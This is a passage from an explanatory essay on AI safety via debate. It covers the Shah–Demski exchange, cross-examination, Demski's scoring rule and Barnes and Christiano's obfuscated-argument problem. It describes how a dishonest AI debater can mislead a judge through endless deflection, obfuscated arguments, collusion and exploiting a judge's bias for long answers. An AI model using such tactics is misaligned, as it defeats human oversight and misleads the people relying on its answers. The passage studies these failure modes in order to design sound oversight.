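Bob names 1, 2 and 3, and the judge rules for him because only one of them is even. Alice could have hidden the mistake in another lemma, but she had to make one somewhere. A judge with correct subanswers never accepts a wrong answer, so a false claim always rests on a false lemma or a bad inference.

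However, a liar's tree need not end. Weak factored cognition provides finite trees only for correct answers, and Alice might support each false lemma with another indefinitely. Bob can avoid this if the rules let him state and defend the correct answer to the disputed question, because that answer has a finite tree.

### Which answers have a finite tree

Shah's proof is short because most of its conclusion follows directly from its hypothesis, which Demski doubted. He asked Shah to suppose that Plato ate fish for lunch two days before he met Socrates, and that no evidence of it survives. "Fish" is then the true answer to the question of what Plato ate for lunch that day, but no argument of any length exists for it.

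Shah agreed that debate would not produce "fish". He defined a correct answer as the one we would want an AI system to give if we knew everything it knew, or one that people would be justified in believing after long reflection. The correct answer about Plato's lunch is therefore that nobody can tell, perhaps with a guess based on what ancient Greeks usually ate. If Bob disagrees, Alice can challenge him to give a better answer, and he will fail. Shah set aside questions where an AI system knows something it can't justify to people.

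He later said that for much of the discussion he had defined an honest answer more narrowly, as one whose supporting arguments eventually have no defeaters. He called this an interesting theoretical exercise that doesn't match reality. On that reading, the hypothesis is close to true by definition, and the proof shows only that debate finds the answers people can eventually confirm through argument. That would still be useful, but it leaves open how many important questions have such answers.

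Shah also tried to derive the trees from Demski's assumption that every bad argument has a defeater. He built a tree by taking the best defeater of an answer, then the best defeater of that defeater, and so on until one side conceded. Demski objected that some leaves of the tree are claims such as "this argument has no defeater", which a person can't check without knowing how perfect debaters would play. Shah replied that these claims are true when both debaters play perfectly, so the judge could take them on trust. Demski accepted that someone with a debate system already in equilibrium could do this. But during training nobody has such a system, so the judge would be relying on the result that training is supposed to produce.

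Even where a finite tree exists, it may be too deep to use. Suppose Alice supports her count of the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰ by removing one number at a time. The count up to any number equals the count up to the number before it, plus one if the number is prime. Each step is easy to verify, but the tree has about 10³⁰ levels. At one challenge per second, Bob could keep the debate going for 4 × 10²² years. The halving method from the previous section needs only 100 rounds for the same claim, but some questions may have only very deep trees.

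Shah accepts this and expects that for some questions the depth grows faster than any polynomial, in which case the PSPACE theorem would not cover them. For a debate limited to N steps, his proof would work only if every correct answer had a tree of depth at most N, which he presumes is false. The proof therefore gives no length at which people could stop a debate and trust the result.

### A rival argument that never ends

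In the second divisibility debate, Bob could have won faster by pointing out that 2³ − 2 is 6, which isn't divisible by 24. This refutes Alice's opening claim without disputing any of her lemmas, and it would be odd to forbid it. But step 3 of Shah's proof requires Bob to dispute one of Alice's subanswers, and Demski showed what a dishonest debater can do without that requirement.

In Demski's example, a user asks what 2 + 2 is. Alice answers 4 and gives three subclaims: 2 − 1 is 1, 2 + 1 is 3, and 1 + 3 is 4. She has moved one unit from the first number to the second, which leaves the total unchanged. Bob answers 5. He argues that 2 + 3 is 6, and 3 is one more than 2, so 2 + 2 must be one less than 6.

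Alice asks Bob which of her subclaims is wrong. Bob says he doesn't know, because her argument tree might be enormous and could take him a long time to examine, but he says his own argument shows that hers must contain a mistake. He then asks her to find the mistake in his argument.

If Alice accepts, she will dispute the claim that 2 + 3 is 6, and Bob can continue in the same way:

| Level | Bob's claim | His reason |
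|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 + 2 = 5 | 2 + 3 = 6, and 2 is one less than 3 |
| 1 | 2 + 3 = 6 | 2 + 4 = 7, and 3 is one less than 4 |
| 2 | 2 + 4 = 7 | 2 + 5 = 8, and 4 is one less than 5 |
| 3 | 2 + 5 = 8 | 2 + 6 = 9, and 5 is one less than 6 |

Each inference is valid, because each sum would be right if the next one were, but every sum is too large by one. Bob never has to contradict himself, since he can always pass the error to the next level. Any judge who can add would stop him immediately, so the sums represent claims that the judge can't check directly. Alice's tree ends after one level, but the debate never reaches that end because Bob has drawn her into debating his tree instead.

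Alice can ask Bob how many levels his argument has. If he says 1,000 and the debate has no limit, she can follow him down to the claim that 2 + 1,002 is 1,005, which, by his own account, the judge should be able to check. But if the debate will stop at some unknown point, he can name a number so large that they are unlikely to reach the last level. He can also avoid answering.

Demski therefore accepted Shah's proof if either the debate must follow the first debater's claims, or the debate is truly unlimited and the judge can force the debaters to answer questions. The judge could do this, for example, by assuming that anyone who keeps dodging questions is lying.

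Shah preferred rules that make each side present a case and challenge the other's, and cited those of Barnes and colleagues. Demski replied that these rules don't prevent the trick. As a deliberately pessimistic assumption, they let the dishonest debater choose which disputed objection the next round takes up, so Bob can keep choosing one about his own argument. Shah proposed exploring both trees in parallel, which would take only twice as much work, and Demski agreed that this would not be hard to arrange. Alice's side of the debate then reaches a leaf after finitely many rounds, and the judge can rule for her while Bob's side is still going.

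They disagreed more about what the judge should infer if Bob never names a flaw in Alice's argument. Shah thought this was a bad sign for Bob, since it suggests that he expects to lose if the debate follows her tree. Demski said that in Bob's place he would tell the judge he wasn't conceding, because Alice might have hidden a contradiction deep in a complex argument. A judge can't simply dismiss this reply, since an honest debater facing an obfuscated argument would have to say the same thing.

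Barnes and Christiano encountered a simpler kind of endless debate. When their rules picked a debater at random to decide which part of the argument to examine next, the dishonest debater could ask the same question on every turn, and the debate might never reach anything the judge could understand. They changed the rules so that prolonging the argument uses up a debater's score. After each round, both debaters say whether they will give up a small part of their score to continue. If neither will, the debate ends. If only one will, that debater chooses the next topic, and if both will, a random draw decides who chooses.

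### Cross-examination

Bob's trick works because he builds his tree as he goes. Cross-examination, here meaning questioning a copy of the opponent, prevents this. Under the rules of Barnes and colleagues, a debater may pick an earlier statement and question a copy of the opponent as it was just after making that statement. The question can be up to 200 characters long, and the copy doesn't know what has happened in the debate since. The debater may ask the same question about ten times and show the judge whichever answer it likes.

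They introduced cross-examination to deal with ambiguity. In one of their debates, about how many primes there are up to 20, the dishonest debater claims that there are two "between 5 and 10". If the range includes 5, this is true, but 5 also belongs to the range below, so the debater has counted it twice. If the range excludes 5, the claim is false because the only prime in it is 7. Without cross-examination, the debater could wait to see which point the opponent attacked and then choose the convenient meaning. A copy of the debater questioned beforehand has to choose a meaning without knowing which point the opponent will attack. In the example, the copy excludes 5, and the honest debater disputes the count.

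The same method works against arguments that never end. Demski had worried that debaters could support false answers with endless trees of argument. A commenter from the team behind the rules replied that cross-examination in effect commits each debater to an entire tree, and the opponent then points to its weakest node or to a branch that doesn't end. In the example about 2 + 2, Alice could ask copies of Bob how many levels his argument has and what he claims at the last one. If they say 1,000, she can take the judge straight to the sum at the bottom. If they give different numbers, she can show the judge the inconsistency, and if they say the argument has no last level, she has found its flaw.

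According to Barnes and colleagues, cross-examination raises the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP, the exponential-time version of NP, contains the yes-or-no problems where a yes answer has a proof, possibly exponentially long, that a computer can check in exponential time. *weak hch accesses exp* also gives PSPACE for debate without cross-examination and NEXP for debate with it.

Barnes and colleagues illustrate the source of the extra power with a program that runs for 2ⁿ steps and has more memory than the judge could read about in the whole debate. Bob lies about the result. Alice can no longer find the error by halving the computation, because Bob can only describe the memory at the halfway point loosely, and his description fits a huge number of exact states. Some of these states are consistent with the first half of the computation and others with the second, so Alice can't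 tell which half to dispute.

With cross-examination, Alice can ask copies of Bob for any single bit of the memory at any step. If the copies answer consistently, their answers together amount to a complete record of the computation, though nobody has written it down. Since the result is false, the record must contain a wrong step. Alice and Bob are copies of the same model, so she knows what his copies would answer and can steer the debate to that step. The judge then needs to check only the few bits involved. If Bob changes one of them to make the step look right, Alice shows the judge what his copies said.

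This assumes that Alice can find one wrong step in an exponentially long record, which takes unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano later wrote that if the debaters can only do polynomial amounts of work, a judge can trust debate only for problems in MA. For these problems, a yes answer has a short proof that the judge can check quickly using random choices.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives a version of cross-examination for problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. As in the circuit method of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the judge checks only the one step the debaters dispute. If the computation has T steps, the debaters do work proportional to T log T, while the judge's work grows only with log T. A developer can obtain the copies of a debater needed for cross-examination by running the same language model several times, or by removing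 the earlier messages from its context.

Cross-examination may make training less stable. A dishonest debater does best if its copies agree with one another but its opponent, another copy of the same model, can't predict their answers. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players. Teammates must make the same move or their team loses, but the other team can predict any method they use to coordinate. Barnes and colleagues think that debate with cross-examination has no equilibrium. If so, cross-examination gives debate its greatest theoretical power but also removes the equilibrium that Shah's argument for honesty depends on.

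### When a program can check the whole proof

Weak factored cognition holds most clearly for formal proofs. A proof-checking program tests whether each line follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a complete formal proof is a finite tree in which the program can verify every leaf and every inference. AI systems can write such proofs. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad with formal proofs that the proof checker Lean verified.

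Questions like these hardly need a second debater. A proof checker reads every line, so nobody has to choose which branch it examines. The debate ends after one statement, as with the seating plan in the discussion of NP. Barnes and Christiano make a similar point about informal arguments. If the debaters have enough computing power to examine every step, they could write out their arguments in full and let a model trained to imitate a human judge look for mistakes. A second debater becomes useful when the proof is too long to write out, or when its steps need human judgement.

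Confirming a theorem also doesn't show that it is the one people needed. Suppose a checker has confirmed that a software library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Whether the library is safe enough for a particular product still depends on how people will use it, and two debaters could usefully argue about that.

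## The view that a debate can go on for ever without favouring the truth

Shah's proof works because the argument for the truth eventually reaches something the judge can check. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski tried to justify debate without that condition. He started with an optimistic assumption about bad arguments but ran into difficulty with good ones.

### Bad arguments and their defeaters

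The assumption grew out of a thought experiment in Armstrong's *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?* (2019), which imagined a world that is terrible by human standards but looks fine however closely people examine it. A powerful AI system could seemingly build one, since people can understand only a limited set of descriptions, and nothing guarantees that every world those descriptions don't cover is good. But Armstrong argued that a trustworthy AI system could always at least summarise what was wrong. Human values come from people, so some procedure must lead from people to their values. The system could name the value that the world violates and the part of the procedure that produced that value. If even that were impossible, it would be hard to say in what sense the world violated human values.

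One reader who commented on *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?* was unconvinced, and compared such a world to a true mathematical statement that has no proof, and to bad art, which people can recognise without being able to explain what is wrong with it.

Demski applied Armstrong's idea to advice from AI systems. If people could always get honest objections to a plan, they could avoid the worst plans. But training an AI system to object doesn't guarantee honest objections, because it may learn to argue persuasively against almost anything, and nobody has a list of sound objections to check it against. Demski therefore assumed that every bad objection has a defeater, which is an explanation of why it is bad, and that every bad defeater has a defeater too. A commenter pointed out that this is a stronger assumption than Armstrong's. Even if a simple description of the flaw exists, the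 judge still has to see that it fits the argument.

### Good arguments may have defeaters too

Demski had in mind a judge who makes mistakes. For example, when an AI system plans delivery routes, the judge might approve any route described as "peaceful" or "democratic" without checking its length. Demski assumed that people can correct such mistakes once someone explains them. The extra rounds of debate then correct the judge's mistakes rather than extend the range of questions the judge can decide. He therefore expected debate to handle problems like those in NP, but was unsure about the rest of PSPACE.

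But if one word can persuade the judge to accept a bad route, another may persuade the judge to reject a good one. Demski thought it prudent to assume that everything has a convincing reply somewhere among all possible strings of text. A commenter on his essay imagined a person with a popular-science understanding of quantum mechanics who spends a week talking to two superintelligent systems and then takes a mathematical test. One system tries to raise the person's score and the other tries to lower it, but the person doesn't know which is which. The commenter expected the person to do badly, because a few well-chosen half-truths can spoil a fragile understanding.

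If every statement has a convincing reply, whoever speaks last wins. Suppose Alice has given the right answer and Bob has no honest case left. If Bob concedes, he loses, but if he continues, he has about an even chance of having the last word. Barnes and colleagues noticed a similar incentive under their own rules, where a dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning should raise any objection with more than a 10% chance of success.

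Kovařík and Carey's puzzle about hidden digits shows how much the last speaker can control. Suppose there are two digits, both ones, and the question is whether the number of ones is odd or even. The judge believes ones are rare, and each debater may reveal one true fact.

- If the first speaker reveals a one, the judge assumes that the other digit is zero and leans towards "odd". The second speaker can keep that verdict by revealing something irrelevant, or change it to "even" by revealing the other digit.
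- If the first speaker reveals something irrelevant, the judge leans towards "even". The second speaker can keep that verdict with another irrelevant fact, or change it to "odd" by revealing a one.

The second speaker can therefore get either verdict without telling a lie. More generally, Kovařík and Carey prove that speaking second is never a disadvantage in their model. If two optimal debaters give different answers, the second speaker gains, on average, the distance between those answers. Choosing the order at random is fair to the debaters but doesn't make the verdict more accurate. Kovařík and Carey suggest testing a debate by reversing the order, since a significant change in the rewards means the debate is probably far from tracking the truth.

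The order of the arguments doesn't matter when they are independent pieces of evidence, such as questionnaire answers from unrelated people. Each argument then shifts the judge's belief by an amount that doesn't depend on the others, so once both debaters have used their strongest points, the judge's final belief is the same whoever went first. Who speaks last matters when a new statement can reverse the meaning of earlier ones, as each new digit does in the puzzle.

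An endless exchange may also become too slow to follow. Another commenter asked what would happen if each speaker needed twice as long as the previous one to explain why the latest point has an exception. If the first statement took ten minutes, the tenth would take 85 hours.

### Making a lie cost more than it earns

Demski's solution was a new scoring rule. One debater opens with a proposal, and the two then take turns. After each turn, the judge assesses the new statement as if nothing will defeat it. A debater who gives a convincing defeater gains 1 point, and the opponent loses 2. Conceding or saying something unconvincing scores nothing. The debate may stop at random after any turn, and stops when neither debater has more to say. In the debate about the $100 bill, each side defeats the other once, so both finish with −1.

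In an ordinary debate, only the final verdict counts, so a liar who is losing has an incentive to keep attacking honest arguments. Demski wanted that debater to concede instead. In Demski's scheme, points accumulate, so past losses don't change what a debater can gain or lose next.

Losing 2 points rather than 1 matters because the debate may stop before the opponent can reply. Let p be the probability that it stops after a given turn, r the probability that the opponent refutes a lie if it continues, and d the number of points lost in a defeat. A lie that convinces the judge earns 1 point immediately and loses d points with probability (1 − p) × r. Its average score is therefore

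1 − (1 − p) × r × d

and lying pays if r is less than 1 / ((1 − p) × d). The table shows the results when p is 0.1.

| Points lost in a defeat | Average score for a lie if refutation is certain | Lying pays if the chance of refutation is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 | anything up to 100% |
| 2 | 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 | below 56% |
| 3 | 1 − 2.7 = −1.7 | below 37% |

A lie that the opponent is sure to refute is still worth trying if the penalty is 1 point, because there is a one-in-ten chance that the debate will end before the opponent can answer. Raising the penalty to 2 points makes such a lie lose points on average, as long as the debate is more likely to continue than to stop.

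A larger penalty would deter more lies, but it would also discourage honest replies. Suppose Bob has lied and Alice knows how to refute him. Refuting him gains her 1 point, but she loses 2 if Bob then finds a convincing dishonest answer. By the same formula, she should reply only if the chance that he finds one is below 56%, or below 37% if the penalty is 3 points.

Shah pointed out that the first debater could then lie and the second concede, because an honest refutation would only invite another lie. Demski agreed that this was "really bad". It meant that the chance of a dishonest comeback had to stay below about half in every case, which he called a high bar.

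A debater who calls out a lie may also fail to convince the judge. Demski estimated that calling out a lie is worthwhile only if an honest refutation is at least twice as likely to succeed as a dishonest answer to it. Some lies are easier to make convincing than others, so a general argument for honesty would hold only if even the easiest lie were twice as hard to make convincing as the hardest true refutation.

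### The case for keeping debate zero-sum

Kovařík had argued against changes of this kind earlier in 2020, in *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate*. In his example, a debater notices a fatal but hard-to-explain flaw in the opponent's proposal. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5%, but would have a 10% chance of confusing the judge.

Suppose Alice and Bob are evenly matched unless Alice points out the flaw. Pointing it out has a 10% chance of confusing the judge, and gives her a 55% chance of winning if the judge isn't confused. If a confused judge declares a draw, worth half a win, pointing out the flaw raises her expected score from 50% to 54.5%. But if both debaters lose whenever the judge is confused, it lowers her expected score to 49.5%, and she does better by not mentioning the flaw.

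Kovařík argues that, in general, when the total reward can change, the debaters share an interest in keeping it high, and exposing a flaw may lower it. They have no such shared interest in a zero-sum game, where the total never changes. He suggests testing any proposed rule by imagining that the debaters are greedy and extremely clever people.

Beth Barnes, one of the researchers behind the OpenAI debate rules, raised the related worry that debaters might learn to collude. Demski replied that this treats the training process too much like a person. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, although both do better if neither betrays than if both do. A model rewarded only for the immediate result should learn to betray. He acknowledged that a model might still develop goals of its own and collude to pursue them, and that preventing this would require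 other safeguards.

He also accepted that his game resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma if a dishonest reply is always available, since a debater can gain 1 point by making the opponent lose 2. When p is 0.1 and neither debater ever concedes, the exchange lasts ten turns on average, and the debaters lose an average of 10 points between them. The debater who starts the exchange loses about 4.2, and the other about 5.8. A debater who doubts that the opponent is honest may therefore reasonably concede at once.

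Honest debaters also concede at once, because they have nothing to object to. A short debate is therefore not evidence that the debaters are honest. Short debates give honest debaters little practice in exposing lies, which they need if one of them starts lying again.

### Why no scoring rule can single out honesty

Shah questioned whether debate needed the new scoring rule. He said that a losing debater may carry on arguing, but this doesn't affect the equilibrium, which depends on who wins. Demski accepted that ordinary zero-sum debate has an honest equilibrium, but he considered it very weak. Once Alice has given the right answer, Bob does equally well on average by conceding or by starting an endless argument. He could be honest until he would have to concede, and then lie. He loses nothing by doing this against a perfect opponent, and he may beat an imperfect one.

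Shah then argued that if every statement has a defeater, no scoring rule can make honesty the only equilibrium. The score depends on what the judge accepts, and the judge accepts honest and dishonest defeaters alike. For any honest strategy, there should be another that earns the same score but is dishonest at least some of the time. Whatever the rule, he expected that either the first debater would say something and the second would concede, or both would keep replying and the last speaker would win.

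In Demski's game, if p is 0.1 and a convincing reply always exists, the size of the penalty determines whether the debate continues. With a 1-point penalty, a debater about to speak can expect to gain about half a point from an endless exchange, so neither debater has a reason to stop. With a 2-point penalty, a debater whose opponent is sure to reply does best to concede.

Shah's argument is informal and covers only information from the debate itself. Demski imagined a tool that could look inside a neural network and detect when the network was working out how to mislead people. Developers could then penalise lying directly. This would suit Demski's game, which aims for both debaters to be honest. In ordinary debate, the penalty might stall training, because one debater is supposed to defend a worse answer.

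How well honesty does therefore depends on how many lines of argument end. Shah distinguished three cases:

| Lines of argument that end | Result |
|---|---|
| All of them, before the turns run out | Honesty wins and is the only equilibrium. |
| None of them | A dishonest debater always has a reply. Honesty is one of several equilibria. |
| Most of them | Honesty usually does better, but sometimes a dishonest strategy does equally well. |

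Whether a long debate favours the truth can depend on whether all honest statements have a convincing dishonest reply, or only most of them. Suppose nine in ten do, and that chance decides which ones. A liar could then answer 20 honest statements in a row about 12% of the time, and 50 in a row only 0.5% of the time, so a long debate would strongly favour the truth. If every honest statement has such a reply, extra rounds make no difference. But the liar also helps choose the subject, and Demski worried that a dishonest debater could steer the conversation towards topics where the replies never run out.

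This led Demski to add a note to the essay withdrawing the benefit he had claimed for his scoring rule. He had introduced the rule to stop a dishonest debater from arguing for ever. If a convincing lie is always available, the judge can't tell an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one, even with the rule. If convincing lies are hard to find, the dishonest debater will run out of them even without the rule. He concluded that the situation would have to be "pretty weird" for the rule to be useful.

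Later theorists have mostly kept the game zero-sum and added assumptions that exclude Shah's worst case. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) counts a protocol as successful only if every equilibrium leads the first debater to answer almost all questions correctly. Buhl and colleagues require both debaters to be honest when each plays its best response, which they explain as meaning that no dishonest answer would earn more. In Shah's worst case, a dishonest answer earns as much as an honest one, so ruling out higher rewards for lying wouldn't exclude that case.

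*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gives a stronger guarantee than earlier results for questions whose answers aren't too sensitive to small errors in the subanswers. The earlier results allowed the debaters to be dishonest on a small fraction of questions, but under this paper's protocol honesty is the best strategy on every question. The protocol has a fixed depth, so no debater can keep an argument going for ever.

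### Whether lies are hard to find

By the end of the discussion, Shah and Demski agreed about the worst case but not about what to assume instead. Shah thought that at least some honest arguments must have no convincing reply, unless the AI systems can learn from some other source which arguments are good. Demski didn't want to rely on such arguments existing. He thought a sufficiently intelligent opponent might find a convincing reply to anything, but hoped that dishonest replies would be much harder to find during training.

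Training changes a model in many small steps. If both debaters are already honest and good at exposing lies, a small change towards lying would produce clumsy lies. The opponent would refute them, so the next steps would push the model back towards honesty. To benefit from lying, the model would have to learn to lie well in a single step. It could therefore stay honest even if a skilled liar would do just as well.

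Shah agreed that an argument of this kind could support the claim that debate leads to honesty in practice. Demski became somewhat less confident in debate once the argument was made explicit. He had been talking about an honest equilibrium without noticing that it required some convincing lies not to exist, rather than just to be hard to find. He also thought it would be hard to become confident in the assumptions about training.

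Recent experiments give his hope mixed support. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models argued more persuasively for positions they already believed. The paper treats this as preliminary support for the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But the second speaker had an advantage in the same experiments.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studied debate training with an AI judge on mathematical problems. In preliminary runs with no limits on what the critic could write, the critic quickly came to dominate by writing at length, because the judge favoured long answers. In a separate experiment, a critic trained to convince the judge of the truth improved only slowly, so in these cases exploiting the judge was easier to learn than arguing honestly. The main experiments constrained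 the critic's turn, and debate then kept the judge's performance stable. The paper warns that an AI judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from plausible talk on questions without a clear right answer.

### Surviving one reply and surviving the whole debate

In reply to Barnes, Demski distinguished two kinds of honesty, which he called a-honesty and b-honesty. A statement has one-step honesty if no single honest reply would make the judge stop believing it. It has multi-step honesty if the judge would still believe it after an honest debate of many steps. Each definition refers to itself, because the replies must be honest in the same sense.

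A single reply can test a claim about a delivery route. If Alice misstates the length of a road, Bob can name the road and the judge can look it up. But if she gives a slightly wrong total for the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰, a single reply may not be enough to show the error. Bob needs the halving method, which works only if he chooses the half containing the error each time. A judge who can count only on one-step honesty should therefore trust Alice's claim about the route but not her total for the primes.

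Demski thought that training could establish one-step honesty gradually. At first, some replies would expose false opening statements, so the debaters would learn to open honestly. In the same way, they would then learn to make the first replies honest, then the replies to those, and so on. Multi-step honesty is harder to establish gradually because it depends on the rest of the debate being honest already. Until then, debaters may do better by pushing a contradiction further down the argument than by helping to locate it.

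Barnes doubted that one-step honesty would be enough for a judge. Under the OpenAI rules, the judge assumes that one debater is honest, and so can rely on an undisputed claim when assessing the claims above it. If the judge can't rely on such claims, a reasonable share of them must be false, and a few false claims can ruin a whole argument. If each claim had a 1% chance of being false, independently of the others, about 90% of arguments with ten claims would contain no errors, but only about one in 23,000 arguments with 1,000 claims would be free of them. Barnes concluded that people might have to run an enormous number of debates to get one good answer.

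Demski replied that he was defending debate only for problems like those in NP, where the explanation is short even if the answer is hard to find. He also said that well-trained debaters should give the best answer straight away, so nobody would need to keep running debates until a good answer turned up.

They also disagreed about what the judge should assume during training. Barnes said the judge could assume that one debater is honest without trusting every answer. It could trust an answer that one debater gives and the other doesn't challenge, but if they gave different answers, it wouldn't know which to believe. Demski accepted this for debaters who are already honest. Early in training, however, many unchallenged answers may be false, and he didn't want the judge to have to pretend they were true.

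For longer arguments, Demski suggested letting the judge start smaller debates about individual points. Barnes thought this amounted to trusting the lower claims after all. Demski agreed that it would cause similar problems at first, so he proposed working in stages. Developers would first train the debaters with an unaided judge until they reached one-step honesty. They would then freeze that version and use it to help the judge check harder claims while they trained the next one. The new debaters might be dishonest for a while as they adapted to the stronger judge, but once their behaviour stabilised, developers could repeat the process. Each stage would let the judge test longer arguments in one step. The plan depends on reaching one-step honesty in the first stage, and Demski said he had no training procedure that would achieve it.

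## The view that the flaw may exist and still not be found in time

Shah and Demski disagreed about whether arguments over hard questions come to an end. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano described the obfuscated argument problem, which remains even when arguments do end. A false argument may be finite and contain a step that the judge would reject at once, but neither debater may know which step it is. Barnes and Christiano had no fix for this problem.

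### Physics debates between people

The problem came out of tests with human debaters. In late 2019, Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI had people who knew physics argue in front of judges who didn't. One debater honestly defended the correct answer and the other defended a worse one. Most questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*, whose short problems need careful thought but little calculation. One problem is whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide.

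At first, the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them or changed the subject, and even clever judges who spent about an hour on a debate couldn't decide reliably. The team therefore introduced structured rounds. Each debater wrote an argument of two to four claims, in at most 250 characters, and then objected to parts of the other's argument. Each could concede or contest an objection, and the next round covered one of the contested objections.

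These rules, together with cross-examination, made it harder to dodge a question, but they didn't help a debater who couldn't find the mistake. One debate was about whether water squirts further from one pipe than from another. Barnes played both sides, and believed that without friction the distances had to be equal, or someone could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, Barnes used Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that the pressure differed between the pipes, so the distances did too. Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't say where. The perpetual motion argument might still have persuaded a judge, but the team wanted each debate to be decided by one small claim, because a judge who doesn't know the subject can't weigh two large arguments against each other.

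The tests became more demanding in 2020. In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, Barnes advertised for people with a talent for physics and deception to try to beat trained honest debaters. The team chose judges who were attentive and reasoned well but got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debates would still be hard for them. By December, Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had studied.

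### The RSA-2048 example

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Nobody has found the primes, but fast tests show that the number isn't prime. Suppose the debate is about whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. Bob, who is honest, says it does. He cites one of these tests and gives a proof that the test works.

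Alice says RSA-2048 has no prime factors. She picks a number X and makes two claims, that there are none below X and that there are none above it. She chooses X so that the two claims seem equally likely to be true.

Bob knows that at least one claim is false, but not which. If he could always tell which, he could factor the number. Suppose he guesses. Alice then splits the disputed range in two and makes the same pair of claims about the two halves. The smaller factor is below 2¹⁰²⁴, so finding it takes about 1,024 halvings, and Bob's chance of guessing correctly every time is about one in 10³⁰⁸.

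Unlike the dishonest debater in Demski's 2 + 2 example, who could always pass the error down to another level, Alice eventually has to claim that a particular number doesn't divide RSA-2048, which the judge can check by long division. The RSA-2048 example is consistent with the PSPACE theorem, which assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who would take the debate directly to a false claim of this kind.

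Barnes and Christiano don't expect this case to defeat debate. Bob could explain that finding a mistake in a short proof is much easier than factoring a huge number. Alice's failure to find a mistake in his proof is then good evidence that it has none, while his failure to find a factor proves little. They worried more about arguments where the honest debater can't point to such a difference.

### One false step in a thousand

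Suppose Alice's argument for a false answer has 1,000 steps, and the answer follows only if all of them are true. One step is false, but neither Alice nor her opponent, Bob, has any idea which one, and they have time to examine only ten. They will find the false step one time in 100. If the judge asks Bob about any single step, he can honestly say only that it is 99.9% likely to be true.

Finding ten true steps gives the judge almost no evidence that the argument has no false steps. A judge who started out thinking the argument had a 50% chance of containing a false step should now put the chance at 49.7%.

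Barnes and Christiano show how to construct such an argument in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true as far as either debater knows. She asserts that A is true, and that if A is true then F is true. Exactly one of these assertions is false, the second if A is true and the first if it isn't. She then supports each assertion with another pair, built so that a true assertion rests on two true ones and a false assertion rests on one true and one false. The number of assertions doubles at each level, so after ten levels there are 1,024 at the bottom, only one of which is false.

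The method for ordinary language is looser. Alice picks a subclaim that would probably be true if her answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say. She argues that it is true and that it supports her answer, then repeats the process. Eventually she is either defending something true or has gathered enough false claims to support almost anything.

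### Why the judge can't reject every long argument

An honest argument can be just as long, and just as dependent on every step.

| | Honest argument | Obfuscated argument |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| False steps | 0 | 1 |
| Its author tells the judge | Every step is true | Every step is true |
| The opponent tells the judge | Some step is false, but I can't say which | Some step is false, but I can't say which |
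| Chance that examining ten steps reveals a false one | 0 | 1 in 100 |

If the judge rejects long arguments whenever the opponent claims they contain a hidden mistake, Alice can defeat any long honest argument by making that claim. If the judge instead accepts every argument in which the opponent can't name a false step, Alice's argument survives too. Exploring both sides' trees in parallel, as Shah suggested, doesn't help if both survive. Buhl and colleagues describe obfuscated arguments as a way for a dishonest debater to force a draw. Barnes told Filan (2021) that draws were as worrying as dishonest wins, because a method that always ends in a draw is useless.

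The honest arguments in the physics debates were long. Barnes and Christiano drew two partial trees, each with about 30 claims despite being less than half filled in. When the debaters disagreed about a leaf, the gap in their confidence was at most about 100% versus 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a leaf to side with the honest debater, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably too much to ask.

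An expert may still sense that something is wrong. Barnes told Filan that a dishonest argument about mechanics might look "a bit fishy" to someone who knows that arguments about energy are usually simpler than arguments about forces. But that sense comes from solving many problems, and it is hard to justify to a judge who hasn't solved any. The judge also can't require debaters to present the reasoning that originally convinced them, because an honest expert may have used a shortcut that a layperson can't follow, and may need a much longer argument to replace it.

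### Why more rounds don't help

In the prime-counting debate, Bob found Alice's error in ten rounds because he knew the true count for every range. If he can't tell which half of a 1,000-step argument contains the false step, he has to guess between the two halves in each round. After ten rounds he reaches a single step, which has a one-in-1,000 chance of being the false one. If Alice splits every step in two, the debate gets one round longer and his chance falls by half.

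Barnes and colleagues worked out a similar case for counting. Suppose both debaters know the exact number of primes up to 2¹⁰⁰, but otherwise can count exactly only in ranges of about a million numbers and have good estimates for larger ones. Alice claims 1,000 primes too many and spreads the excess as evenly as she can. Bob repeatedly picks half of the range to dispute without knowing which half has more errors, so each choice excludes about half of the remaining errors. After ten halvings, about one error remains in the disputed range, but it takes another 70 to reach a range small enough to count. The chance that this final range contains an error is about one in 10²¹.

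Running more debates about the same argument raises the chance of finding a flaw only slowly. If one step in 1,000 is false, the debaters must examine 500 steps for an even chance of finding it and 900 for a 90% chance.

Random checks are much more likely to expose a wrong conclusion if the argument for it can survive a few mistakes. Suppose a conclusion fails only if at least 100 of its 1,000 supporting steps are false. If the conclusion were wrong, ten random checks would have about a 65% chance of finding a false step. Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges might be able to trust only arguments that are either this robust or short enough to search at random. They believed many important decisions depend on arguments that are neither.

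### Remedies and what they give up

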